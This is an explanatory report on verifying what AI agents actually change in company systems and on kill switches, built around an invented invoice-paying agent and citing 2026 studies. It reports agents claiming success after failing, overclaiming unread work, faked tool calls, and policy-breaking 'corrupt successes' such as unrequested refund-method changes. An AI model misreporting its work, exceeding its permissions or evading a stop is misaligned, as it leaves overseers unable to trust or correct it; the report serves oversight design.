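# Independent verification of AI agents' effects, and kill switches for agents in company systems

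## What an agent changes in company systems, and the two jobs this creates

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text only for a person to read, an agent produces text that also triggers actions in other software. Companies now use agents to pay invoices, edit records, change program code and send messages. This gives a company two jobs: establishing what the agent actually changed and being able to stop it in an emergency. Both require knowing where a change takes place in the chain of software between the model and, for example, a bank account.

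The example used throughout is an invented company in the euro area, and all figures about it are also invented. An agent in its accounts department matches about 200 supplier invoices a day to purchase orders and submits payments for those that match. The agent can also edit supplier records, send email, start a subagent (a second agent that works on part of the task) and schedule jobs to run later.

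### From the model's output to a payment

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and starts further agents. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) lists four things a harness must contain: a loop that alternates between the model's reasoning and its actions, an interface to tools, a way to manage what the model reads, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. A tool is an operation the harness offers the model, with a name, a description and a list of the details the model must fill in.

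Suppose the invented invoice agent is to pay a supplier €4,800. The harness sends the model its instructions, the invoice, the matching order and a list of tools, one of which submits payments. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text giving the tool's name, the supplier's number, the invoice number and the amount. Nothing has changed in any company system yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement for that company's models and tells developers to expect several calls in one reply, so a single reply from the invoice agent could lead to several payments.

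The harness now runs the program behind the tool. The company usually wrote that program, or at least operates it. For a few tools, such as web search and code execution on Anthropic's platform, the vendor runs the program on its own servers. In those cases, the company usually sees the call only after the program has finished.

To reach the payment application, the program presents a credential, such as a password, key or access token, which the application uses to recognise the caller and determine what it may do. The credential determines whether the agent can get into a system, even if its instructions tell it to stay out. It also determines whose name appears in the application's log, so if the invented agent works under an accounts clerk's login, the log mixes the agent's payments with the clerk's. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth,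 Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, proposes a project on this problem. The project's aims include letting access systems tell agents from people and linking each action to the identity of the agent that took it.

The payment application checks the credential, accepts the order and writes a record. The change begins to count for the company at this point, because the record goes into a system of record, a system whose data the company treats as authoritative. In the invented company, the ledger is the system of record for payments and the supplier database is the one for account numbers. A company needs to name these systems because the same fact is usually stored in several places and the copies can disagree, for instance when one system copies another's data only once a night.

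The last link is outside the company, at its bank, which debits the account and passes the order to the supplier's bank. For the standard euro transfer, the European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook 2025 Version 1.0* (2024) requires the money to reach the supplier's bank within one banking business day.

Meanwhile, the payment application returns the word "accepted" and a reference number. The harness adds both to the conversation, and the model calls another tool or writes a closing message. The model has no other information about the payment. "Accepted" means only that the application took the order, and the transfer can still fail. If the supplier's account is closed, the supplier's bank has up to three banking business days after settlement to return the money. By then the agent will have finished its run, and its message that it paid the invoice will remain uncorrected.

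### Report, trace and effect

A payment by an agent can involve a report, a trace and an effect. The report is what the agent says it did, for example in its closing message. The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool responses. An effect is a change that the agent's actions made in a system or in the world, whether or not the agent reported it.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a similar distinction using a flight booking. The agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. "Effect" is somewhat broader than Anthropic's "outcome", which covers the final state of the environment. An effect can also be an email that has left the company or a change that nobody asked for. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents* describes an agent that refunds the correct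 invoice but also modifies another customer's record.

A trace is better evidence than a report because the harness records it as the work happens; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging every step among the harness's duties. But the trace records only what the tool returned, not what the application or the bank did afterwards. It is even less complete when an agent uses subagents. In the arrangement that *RocketSmith* (2026) describes, a subagent works in its own conversation, and the harness adds only a summary of its final response to the parent agent's conversation. The parent's trace therefore contains a report of the subagent's work instead of its tool calls.

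The invented €4,800 payment can go wrong in at least three ways while the agent's report remains the same sentence, "Invoice paid".

The agent may have reported a payment that did not go through. Perhaps the model wrote the report without calling the payment tool. Banerjee points out that the model determines anew in each run whether to call a tool, so one run may make the call while another run of the same code only describes it. The call is missing from the trace, so the report is an overclaim, a report of work that the agent's own trace shows it did not do. Or perhaps the agent did call the tool and the application accepted the order, but a bank later returned the transfer. The report and the trace then agree, but both are misleading. Either case is a false success, a report of completion that the state of the system contradicts.

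The company may also have paid twice when the agent reported one payment. Suppose the payment application books a transfer of €4,800, but its response never reaches the program behind the agent's tool. The program waits, then tries again and gets a response, but the application has now booked a second transfer. The trace contains only one call and one response, although the bank statement lists two debits of €4,800.

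In the third case, the money went to the wrong account because someone, possibly the agent itself in an earlier run, had put a stranger's account number into the supplier's record. The tool call contains only the supplier's ID number, and the program looks up the account. This design is sensible (OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in details that the code already has), but it means the tool call doesn't show the wrong account number. The ledger shows the right supplier, the right amount and a closed invoice. Comparing the bank statement with the supplier database does not reveal the error either, because both contain the same wrong account number. To catch it, the company needs an account number that the supplier has confirmed by some other route. A system of record is authoritative because the company decided to treat it that way, and an agent with permission to edit it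 can make it wrong.

### What each power can change, and what the company can take back

The invented agent's five powers differ a good deal in how far their effects reach and in whether the company can undo them.

| Power | What it can change | Whether the company can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Submit payments | The company's bank balance, its ledger, the recipient's balance | Before execution, often; afterwards only through the banks, and the recipient may refuse |
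| Edit supplier records | Account numbers, names and terms on which later payments rely | Yes, if the database keeps the earlier values; payments made in the meantime stand |
| Send email | What people outside the company know, and what they do because of it | No; the company can only send a correction |
| Start a subagent | Whatever the subagent's tools and credentials reach | The company can end the subagent; each of its effects is as reversible as the power behind it |
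| Schedule jobs | Payments, edits and messages at a later time, even after the agent has ended | Yes, until the job runs |

A payment may be reversible only within narrow limits. To get a duplicate back, the company asks its bank to send a recall. The European Payments Council allows a recall for a duplicate or a technical error within 10 banking business days of execution, and for fraud within 13 months. The bank can send only one recall per payment. The recipient's bank then has 15 banking business days to answer, and it may decline because the account is empty or closed, or because the recipient refuses or does not reply.

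A payment to a wrong account leaves the company in a weaker position. If the payer itself selected or entered the wrong number, the European Payments Council's *Guidance On Reason Codes For SCT R-transactions* (2024) provides for a different procedure, called the request for recall by the originator. Under the rulebook, the bank must tell its customer that this request does not guarantee the money's return, which depends on the recipient's consent. The company also cannot simply hold its bank responsible, because the EU's payment services law, *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), treats a payment to the account number on the order as correctly executed with regard to the recipient. The bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money and, if they fail, give the payer the information it needs for a legal claim.

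These periods also set a deadline for checking. If the invented company compares its ledger with its bank statement only at the end of the month, the 10 days will have run out before it finds a duplicate from the first week.

The powers in the other rows of the table are more serious than they look, because how an agent uses one can affect what it does with another. If an agent puts the wrong account number in a record and then pays six invoices to that account, a clerk can correct the record in a minute, but the correction doesn't recover any of the money.

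### Why checking and stopping belong together

In this report, the checker is the program or person that compares evidence of effects with the expected effects. A kill switch is a mechanism outside the agent that ends its ability to act, whether or not it cooperates, and a stop order is the authorised instruction that activates it. "Outside the agent" means outside both the model and the harness because, as the trade publisher TechTarget says, an agent should have no way to ignore, override or disable its own kill switch. Macedo's definition places controls inside the harness. A spending limit there is worth having, but it is not a kill switch in this sense, because a fault in the harness could also disable the limit.

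A company has good reasons to plan the two jobs as one, though it could give the checking to finance and the switch to IT.

A wrong effect is often the only available reason to stop an agent, because a malfunctioning agent's reports can look normal. If the invented agent's 200 payments are spread evenly over an eight-hour day, it makes one every 2.4 minutes. A checker that finds a fault within ten minutes, and can reach someone with authority to order a stop, limits the damage to a handful of payments. If the check runs the next morning, the fault may have affected all 200, even with a kill switch that works within a second, because nobody would have had a reason to use it.

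Stopping an agent, in turn, creates work for the checker, because the stop may fall between two steps that belong together. Suppose the payment application has sent the €4,800 to the bank, but the stop comes before the agent marks the invoice as paid. The invoice is still open in the ledger. If someone restarts the agent without checking, it will match the invoice to its order and pay it again.

The company cannot tell whether a stop worked until it checks the effects. If the agent replies that it has stopped, that is only the agent's own report. A notice from the operating system that the agent's process has ended is better evidence, but it covers only that process, and subagents, programs and scheduled jobs that the agent started can outlast it. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, makes this point about the environments in which developers test AI systems, and proposes a separate verifier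 that checks for running processes, pending tasks and active access rights after a shutdown. Lu adds that a shutdown cannot necessarily undo what an agent has already done to another organisation's systems.

The same reasoning applies to a payment system. The evidence that the invented agent has stopped is that neither the payment application nor the bank shows a new payment order submitted after the stop under the agent's credentials or those of anything it started. Orders the bank already held when the agent was stopped may still go through, so the checker has to go by when each order was submitted to avoid mistaking old payments for a failed stop.

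## How far an agent's own account of its work can be trusted

An agent's report is the easiest evidence for a company to get of what the agent did, because it comes at the end of every run without extra work. In 2026, several groups of researchers measured how often such reports are wrong. They worked mostly in test environments, where a program can check the true result. The error rates they found vary widely with the task and the model, so no single rate can reliably predict how often a particular company's agent will misreport. But the studies help explain when reports go wrong and which parts of a report deserve some trust.

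### How often agents report success after a failure

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes in 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The agents ran on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A program graded each run by comparing the final state of the database with the state the task required. Advani sorted the closing messages of the 1,730 failed runs by searching for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". In a check of 200 runs, human labels matched the automatic ones 91.5% of the time.

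| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes as a share of failures | False successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

The last column is calculated from Advani's counts. In the airline and retail tests, the agents reported success in nearly half of the runs they failed. Because they completed most of their tasks, these false reports occurred in only about one run in ten.

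In the telecom test, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently of the agent. Giving a second party access to the facts may prevent false successes, but Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has just one such domain, with 15 false successes, and its tasks may also differ from those in other domains in other ways.

False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. Advani found that this model's reasoning tended to consist of arguments that the requested action should have worked, without a check of whether it had.

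Advani also examined runs from AppWorld, a test with personal apps for tasks such as email, payments and shopping. There the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database when it finishes, so the count doesn't depend on how it words a message. In 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs, the agent had written "success". Advani left out runs that ended without a status and two of the four agent designs, which wrote "success" whenever they finished. The runs also come from older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. Neither test's count includes runs in which an agent reached the correct result by forbidden steps.

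An agent's report can be wrong because the agent never did the work, because a tool gave it wrong information, or because it misdescribed what it did. These causes call for different remedies.

### Work that the agent never did

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents for overclaims using OverclaimBench. It has five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief. The agents could have read everything, because the files for each task fit into every model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and the researchers did not sabotage any tools. The researchers tested twelve models, eight of them in the vendors' own command-line products, over 1,140 runs in total.

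In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% its report didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. They accompanied 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or a little over half of all runs. The rate ranged from 59.0% of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

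These figures depend on a lenient measure of reading. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if a tool returned even one line from it that occurs in no other file. Failing this test is good evidence that the agent did not read the file, so 67.9% is a conservative count of incomplete reviews. But an agent can pass without reading much of the file. Agents saw every line in only 19.3% of runs, and in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, they saw less than half of the lines. The study does not count an agent as overclaiming if it skimmed every file and then claimed to have read them all in full.

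The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that had touched every file missed 32.4%. The difference comes largely from unread text. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more defects, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review had gaps.

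Smyth and colleagues made their tasks long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates therefore don't carry over to an agent that handles one short invoice at a time. They are more relevant if the invented company asks its agent to check all 900 of its supplier records for duplicates.

Subagents do not solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agent to delegate or forbade it from doing so. Delegation raised the number of complete reviews in most cases. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the final report did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This is consistent with the parent agent receiving only a summary of each subagent's work. Smyth and colleagues also note that Anthropic acknowledges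 in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

### Wrong information from a tool

An agent may carry out every step it reports and still be wrong because a tool returned bad data. Suppose an agent looks up an order for €3,600, but the tool returns €4,800. An invoice for €4,800 will then appear to match the order, and the agent will report a match.

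In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested how often agents notice faults in tool results. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, and Kraishan's software was set to introduce one fault in most of the 1,920 trials. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a message that a tool was unavailable. Others kept the result's format but made its content wrong, for instance by changing a number by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value.

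Even the 58.8% probably overstates how well the agents recognised wrong values. In trials without any fault, agents reported a problem 26.8% of the time, partly because the test environments produce some genuine errors. Kraishan also added a line to the prompt telling the agent to check each result, but it made no difference to detection.

Other tests had similar results. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents went on to use a plausible wrong value in 42.2% of cases, but never used an error message as if it were data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, introduced faults into 2,100 runs with real files and databases and found that 17.3% ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The share rose to 38.3% when the fault was a partial result, such as a table with half its rows missing. One agent added up the rows it had received and reported total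 revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. When the system refused access to a file, agents honestly reported the failure in 78.1% of runs. Two of the four models tested were older Llama models, but partial results were the fault most likely to produce a false answer in all four.

When an agent reports no problem, that is therefore only weak evidence that its tools worked. The people who build the tools can do something about this. For example, a program that returns the first 100 of 250 open invoices should also return the total and a plain statement that the list is incomplete.

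### Wrong descriptions of work that took place

Sometimes an agent has done the work but its report describes it wrongly. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) checked ten announcements of code fixes on AITRAP, a live platform for AI agents. They confirmed six fixes in the files that the announcements named. Two more were in a different file, and one was in a different directory. They initially found that the last fix was absent, but could not reproduce that finding.

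The four cases are therefore not evidence that the fixes were missing. In two of them, the change was in a different file from the one announced, and Lei and Lei could not tell whether the change had gone into the wrong place or the announcement contained the wrong file name. The study is weak evidence about agents in general. It covers ten claims on one platform, Lei and Lei operate several accounts in the system they checked, and one of those accounts, run by a human author, made the announcements.

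The same ambiguity could arise with payments. If the invented agent reports that it paid invoice 1043, but the payment reference belongs to invoice 1034, it may have paid the wrong invoice or written the wrong number. A clerk who reads only the report can't tell which, and the two errors need different corrections.

An agent may also have the right information and disregard it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, a verification agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the result as verified. The percentages are rough because a language model labeled the runs and no human checked its labels.

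Wang and colleagues also found reports that no agent had written. In 25 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the model, and the harness then issued a final answer. This finding is firmer than the percentages above because the researchers identified the cases with a simple text search. A company should check whether its harness can issue a final answer after the model has stopped.

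### Why a false report need not be a lie

None of these causes requires an intent to deceive. Smyth and colleagues identify overclaims by comparing the report with the trace, without judging intent, and suggest that training may be responsible. If a grader rewards a convincing final message as highly as finished work, training does little to teach the model the difference. The grader may even rate a report that mentions gaps lower than one that describes the work as complete.

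They did not test this explanation, but they cite some support for it. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing such claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench still had misleading reports.

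Agents can also deliberately falsify accounts of their work. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. An agent's motive doesn't change whether a payment was made, but a falsified trace can mislead a checker who relies on it.

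### Checks by the agent itself or by a second model

The simplest remedy would be to have the agent check its own work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined how well this works with ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They found the point where each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and graded it with the test's official program. They then compared the grade with the result of the agent's own check.

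The agents checked their solutions in 99.53% of cases but detected only 61.43% of the wrong ones, and they repaired only 49.36% of the errors they detected. When a check found an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time, but solutions that passed a check were right only 51.52% of the time. An agent's statement that it checked its result and found no errors is therefore weak evidence that the result is correct. Self-checks are still worth having, since the share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the run.

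A company might instead have a second model read the trace and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on 295 tau2-bench runs, with several sets of instructions, and measured their performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

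The highest score by any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the trace. The same model scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. Regardless of the actual outcome, three of them rated runs with phrases such as "has been processed" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted failure.

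On AppWorld, where the judges saw mainly a list of the agent's calls to the apps, the best AUROC was 0.54. Advani found that the judges tended to treat long, complex lists of calls as signs of success, even when the agent had only read data. The low AUROC is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges had to separate false successes from admitted failures. The task had failed in both groups, so a perfect judge could have rated all the runs alike and scored 0.5. All five judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

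Smyth and colleagues also used a model as a judge, but they gave it a measured list of the files that the agent had and had not touched. The judge only had to compare the agent's report with that list, which is much easier than inferring from a trace whether the work succeeded.

Simple text classifiers did better than Advani's judges. The classifiers learn from labelled examples which words and word pairs tend to occur in false successes. On tau2-bench tasks that were not in their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. A reviewer who checked the 10% of runs that the classifier rated most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge, though half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. At these rates, if 14 of the invented agent's 200 daily reports were false successes, the reviewer would check 20 reports, find 10 of the false successes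 and miss 4.

These results may not transfer to another kind of work. When Advani trained a classifier on airline runs and used it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83. Advani also reports an AUROC of 0.95 on AppWorld, but that classifier separated false successes from admitted failures, which a company can do by reading the status the agent reports.

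A classifier cannot replace checks of the actual system, because a company needs those checks to label the classifier's training examples. Advani recommends using the classifier to decide which runs people should look at first, and checking the system directly when the stakes are high.

### What a report is still good for

A reported problem deserves more trust than a reported success. Luo and colleagues' figures for error signals and passes suggest this, as does Advani's AppWorld data. There, all 454 runs in which the agents wrote "fail" had failed, but so had 1,425 of the 2,014 runs with the status "success". The invented company should therefore investigate whenever its agent reports that a payment didn't go through. It should not pay again before checking, because the payment may have gone through and only the response been lost.

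How likely a success report is to be true depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds at the task. In tau2-bench, where agents completed most tasks, up to about 93% of success reports were true, based on Advani's counts of real and false successes. On AppWorld, about 29% of the older agents' success reports were true. A company can't know how reliable its own agent's reports are until it has checked a sample of them against its systems.

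A report can also make checking faster by including the details needed to find the work. Two of the ten announcements that Lei and Lei examined did not contain enough information for someone else to find the fix. The invented company could avoid this by requiring every report to include the invoice number, the amount, the payment application's reference and a list of anything the agent left undone. The checker can then test each item separately.

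The report format should also let the agent express uncertainty. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes tests in which agents often mentioned a warning that a tool's result was suspect, then gave a number anyway. A short instruction allowing the answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, although the remaining rate varied from 0% to 59% between models. The instruction had no effect when the agent received no evidence of a problem. If the invented agent can choose only between "paid" and "not paid", it cannot report that the payment application never responded, which is when a clerk most needs to check the bank statement.

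## Writing down the expected effects before the agent runs

A clerk who checks an agent's payment against a bank statement needs to know the expected amount. If the clerk takes that amount from the agent's report, an incorrect payment will pass whenever the report contains the same error. The company should therefore write down the expected effects before the run, in a form that a program can compare with the company's records, and keep them where the agent cannot change them.

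*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that compares the changes an agent makes to a database with a list of changes that a person or the company's own software approved in advance. Where the database allows it, EffectMatch cancels changes that differ from the list before they become permanent. The agent must not supply the list, because deriving it from the agent's own tool call would reduce the check to "self-attestation".

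### Postconditions and frame conditions

A postcondition is a statement of what must be true once the task is done, for example that invoice 1043 is paid. A frame condition is a statement of what the task must leave unchanged, such as every other invoice. Both terms come from the specification of computer programs (Abrich, 2026, *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*).

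The frame condition is named after the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes raised in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a program that would decide what to do by inferring, in a formal language, that a strategy would achieve its goal. Such a program cannot infer that invoice 1044 is still open after someone pays invoice 1043 unless its description of a payment includes that fact. The description must also cover everything else that a payment does not affect. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter addressed the problem for software in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (1995).

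A check with only postconditions will miss unrequested changes. A person who reads "pay invoice 1043" assumes that nothing else should change, but a program checks for this only if the requirement is written down. Zhang and colleagues added an unrequested reminder to 12 runs of ToolSandbox, a test with simulated phone apps, and all 12 still passed the test's own checks of whether the agent had reached its goal.

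### A specification for one invoice

The table sets out a specification for the invented agent's €4,800 payment.

| Line of the specification | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| When the agent submits the payment, invoice 1043 is open and the supplier is not blocked | A payment that relies on an outdated approval |
| The run creates exactly one payment order for invoice 1043 | No payment, or a duplicate |
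| The amount is €4,800.00 | A misread invoice or a misplaced decimal point |
| The recipient's account is the one the supplier confirmed by telephone | A stranger's account number in the supplier record |
| Invoice 1043 changes from "open" to "paid" and carries the reference of that payment order | A paid invoice that stays open and invites a second payment; a payment booked to invoice 1034 |
| The run creates no other payment orders and changes no other invoices | Extra payments and edits |
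| The run writes nothing to the supplier database, the list of user permissions or the job scheduler | Altered account numbers, new access rights, jobs that act after the agent has ended |
| Permitted: new record numbers and timestamps, and one notification to the accounts clerk | Repeated notifications; the line also prevents false alarms about the first one |
| The mail server sends one payment notice, to the supplier's address on file, and no other email from the agent | Missing, repeated or misdirected messages |
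| The bank statement shows one debit of €4,800 and no return by the end of the return period | A transfer that the application accepted but a bank later returned |

The line on the supplier database forbids any write, which is stricter than requiring the same contents before and after. If an agent replaces an account number, pays the invoice and restores the old number, comparing the database before and after the run will show no change. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between recording each write and recording the net difference, and require the company to choose between them before the run.

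Among incidental changes, Abrich ignores fields that have no meaning for the task, such as record numbers and timestamps. Notifications are harder to classify, because a database may create them without any request from the agent. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, marking an invoice as paid sets off a trigger, a small program inside the database, which adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch then cancels both changes. If the invented company wants the notification, the specification must list it, so its writer must know what the payment application does on its own. One way to find out is to make a payment by hand in a test copy and record everything that changes.

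An email leaves no trace in the ledger, so its line in the list of expected effects refers to the mail server. A program can check the number of messages, the recipients and the attachments, but it cannot easily check whether the text is true. The company can reduce this problem by making the agent use a fixed template in which software fills in the invoice number and the amount.

Writing ten lines by hand for each of 200 invoices a day is impractical. Zhang and colleagues describe a rule for cancelling orders that takes an order and its current state, selects the items not yet shipped, and calculates the refund and the final status of each item. The same rule produces a different specification for each order. The invented company could write one template and have a program fill in the values from the purchase order and the list of confirmed accounts.

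Writing down the expected effects is harder when the agent has to work out which order an invoice belongs to, because the correct match is not known in advance. The company can then split the run in two. In the first part, the agent proposes a match but cannot make payments. A program or a clerk checks the proposal against the order and finalizes the specification before the agent gets access to the payment tool.

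The agent's credentials, and those of anything it starts, must not give write access to the finished specification or the data behind it. If the program took the account number from the supplier database, which the invented agent can edit, the agent could change the specification by editing the record first. EffectMatch also digitally signs the approved content and ties it to a single execution and to the state of the data at the time. If someone later blocks the supplier, the approval is no longer valid.

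In tests on 12 shopping, customer support and travel tasks, Zhang and colleagues introduced wrong results into 117 runs by leaving out, repeating or altering changes. EffectMatch rejected all of them and accepted all 36 correct runs. A simpler system that cancelled changes only when a tool returned an error accepted all 117 wrong results. The researchers wrote the specifications and chose the faults themselves, so the tests are good evidence that a correct specification catches such errors, but not that a company will write correct specifications.

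### Counts, retries and idempotency keys

Counting payments is especially important when the payment tool submits an order and gets no response. The order may have been lost, the application may have executed it without the response arriving, or the order may still be in transit. Checking the ledger before retrying prevents a duplicate if the application has already executed the order. But if the order is still in transit, the ledger doesn't show it yet, so the agent submits a second order and both go through.

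*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents create duplicates, using simulated services for billing, email and other work. Six frontier models instructed to act exactly once created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs when the application had executed the request and only the response was missing. The rate was 56% when the original request was still on its way, and 74% when the network delivered one request twice. Double delivery produces no error message, so the agent has no reason to check for a duplicate. Across the study, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

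To prevent these duplicates, the sender attaches an identifier called an idempotency key to a request and repeats it unchanged on every retry. The receiving application executes the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. Li's simulated billing service, which follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, rejects a request that reuses a key with a different amount.

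When Li made keys available for every action that could create a duplicate, agents attached one in 98% of runs and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent sent its first attempt without a key or made up a new key for the retry. The invented company should therefore not rely on the model to supply the key. The program behind the payment tool can read it from the specification, which contains one planned payment and can also contain one key for it.

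Some payment applications do not accept keys. The company can instead wait before checking the ledger and retrying, but this works only if it knows how long a request can take to arrive. In Li's tests, when the delay was always 90 seconds and the company waited two minutes, only 1% of runs contained a duplicate. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours and the company waited one hour, 16% of runs still contained one.

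A key protects against repeats of one request but not against two requests for the same debt. If a supplier sends an invoice twice and a clerk registers the copies as 1043 and 1058, the company will have two specifications with different keys, and the agent will pay both invoices. To catch this, each specification also needs a line that limits total payments on the purchase order to the order's value.

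The count should also cover every payment order the run created, including those the agent later reversed. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice. Counting tool calls instead would cause false alarms. Zhang and colleagues repeated a change in 36 runs, and in 27 the repeat made no difference to the result.

### Rules on how the agent gets there

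An agent can produce the right records by forbidden means. If the invented company requires a manager's approval for any payment above €4,000, an agent that pays the €4,800 without asking can still satisfy every line in the table. The specification needs another line requiring the approval system to contain a manager's approval of this invoice, amount and account, with an earlier time than the payment order. The agent must also be unable to write to the approval system.

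Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a correct end state reached through such violations a "corrupt success". In a false success the end state is wrong, so, as Advani points out, no run can be both. Cao and colleagues looked for corrupt successes by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 in the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench.

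GPT-5 also served as the judge. It received the written policy, the details of the correct solution and the full transcript of each run. It then assessed whether the agent had followed the policy, described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A successful run that failed any of these six checks counted as corrupt. By this measure, 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, as were 78% of Mistral-Large-3's successes in the airline tasks.

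These percentages cover more than skipped approvals. In the airline tasks, actions and decisions that broke the policy made up only 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model, while wrong statements about policy or data made up 35% to 65%. A minor misstatement also counts the same as an unauthorised payment.

People who checked the judge's findings mostly agreed with them. Cao and colleagues confirmed 89.3% of a random sample of 150 assessments. They also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt and agreed with 93.8% to 95.2% of those findings, depending on the model. This second check could not reveal violations that the judge had missed, because it covered only marked runs. Some of the runs that GPT-5 judged were also its own.

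Two of the cases have close parallels in an accounts department. In one, a customer asked for a refund as a certificate, the booking system refused, and the agent switched to the customer's gift card without asking. The database then matched the expected state. In the other, the agent looked up a customer and found a regular membership, but described her as a Gold member when it handed the case to a human colleague. The test recorded a success because the database stayed unchanged, as the task required, but the colleague could have granted compensation based on the agent's message.

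A program can check the use of a payment method or the time of an approval if the company keeps records of consent. A person or a second model has to check a message to a colleague by comparing it with the data. Neither kind of check can apply a rule that nobody has written down, a limit that Cao and colleagues acknowledge in their method. If the invented company's clerks have always phoned a supplier out of habit before using a new account number, the specification will not include that step until someone asks them about it.

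### When nobody can list the effects in advance

Suppose the invented company asks its agent to merge the duplicate entries among its 900 supplier records. Nobody could list the correct merges without doing the work first. A frame condition that covers everything would not help either. Abrich notes that comparing the whole end state with an expected one is difficult because some fields legitimately vary and some tasks have several valid results.

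Cao and colleagues found an example in tau-bench. An agent correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket and instead offered a new booking, which the airline's policy allowed. The test would have failed the agent for making the booking, because it counted any change to the database as a failure. The agent passed only because the simulated customer ended the conversation before the booking went through.

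The company can instead set limits on scope, amount and record type. For the merging task, the agent may merge at most 50 pairs of records, only where the tax numbers match, and may not change account numbers or make payments. These limits cap the damage, and a program can check them without a list of the correct merges. They don't test whether each merge is correct, so 50 wrong merges within the limits would pass.

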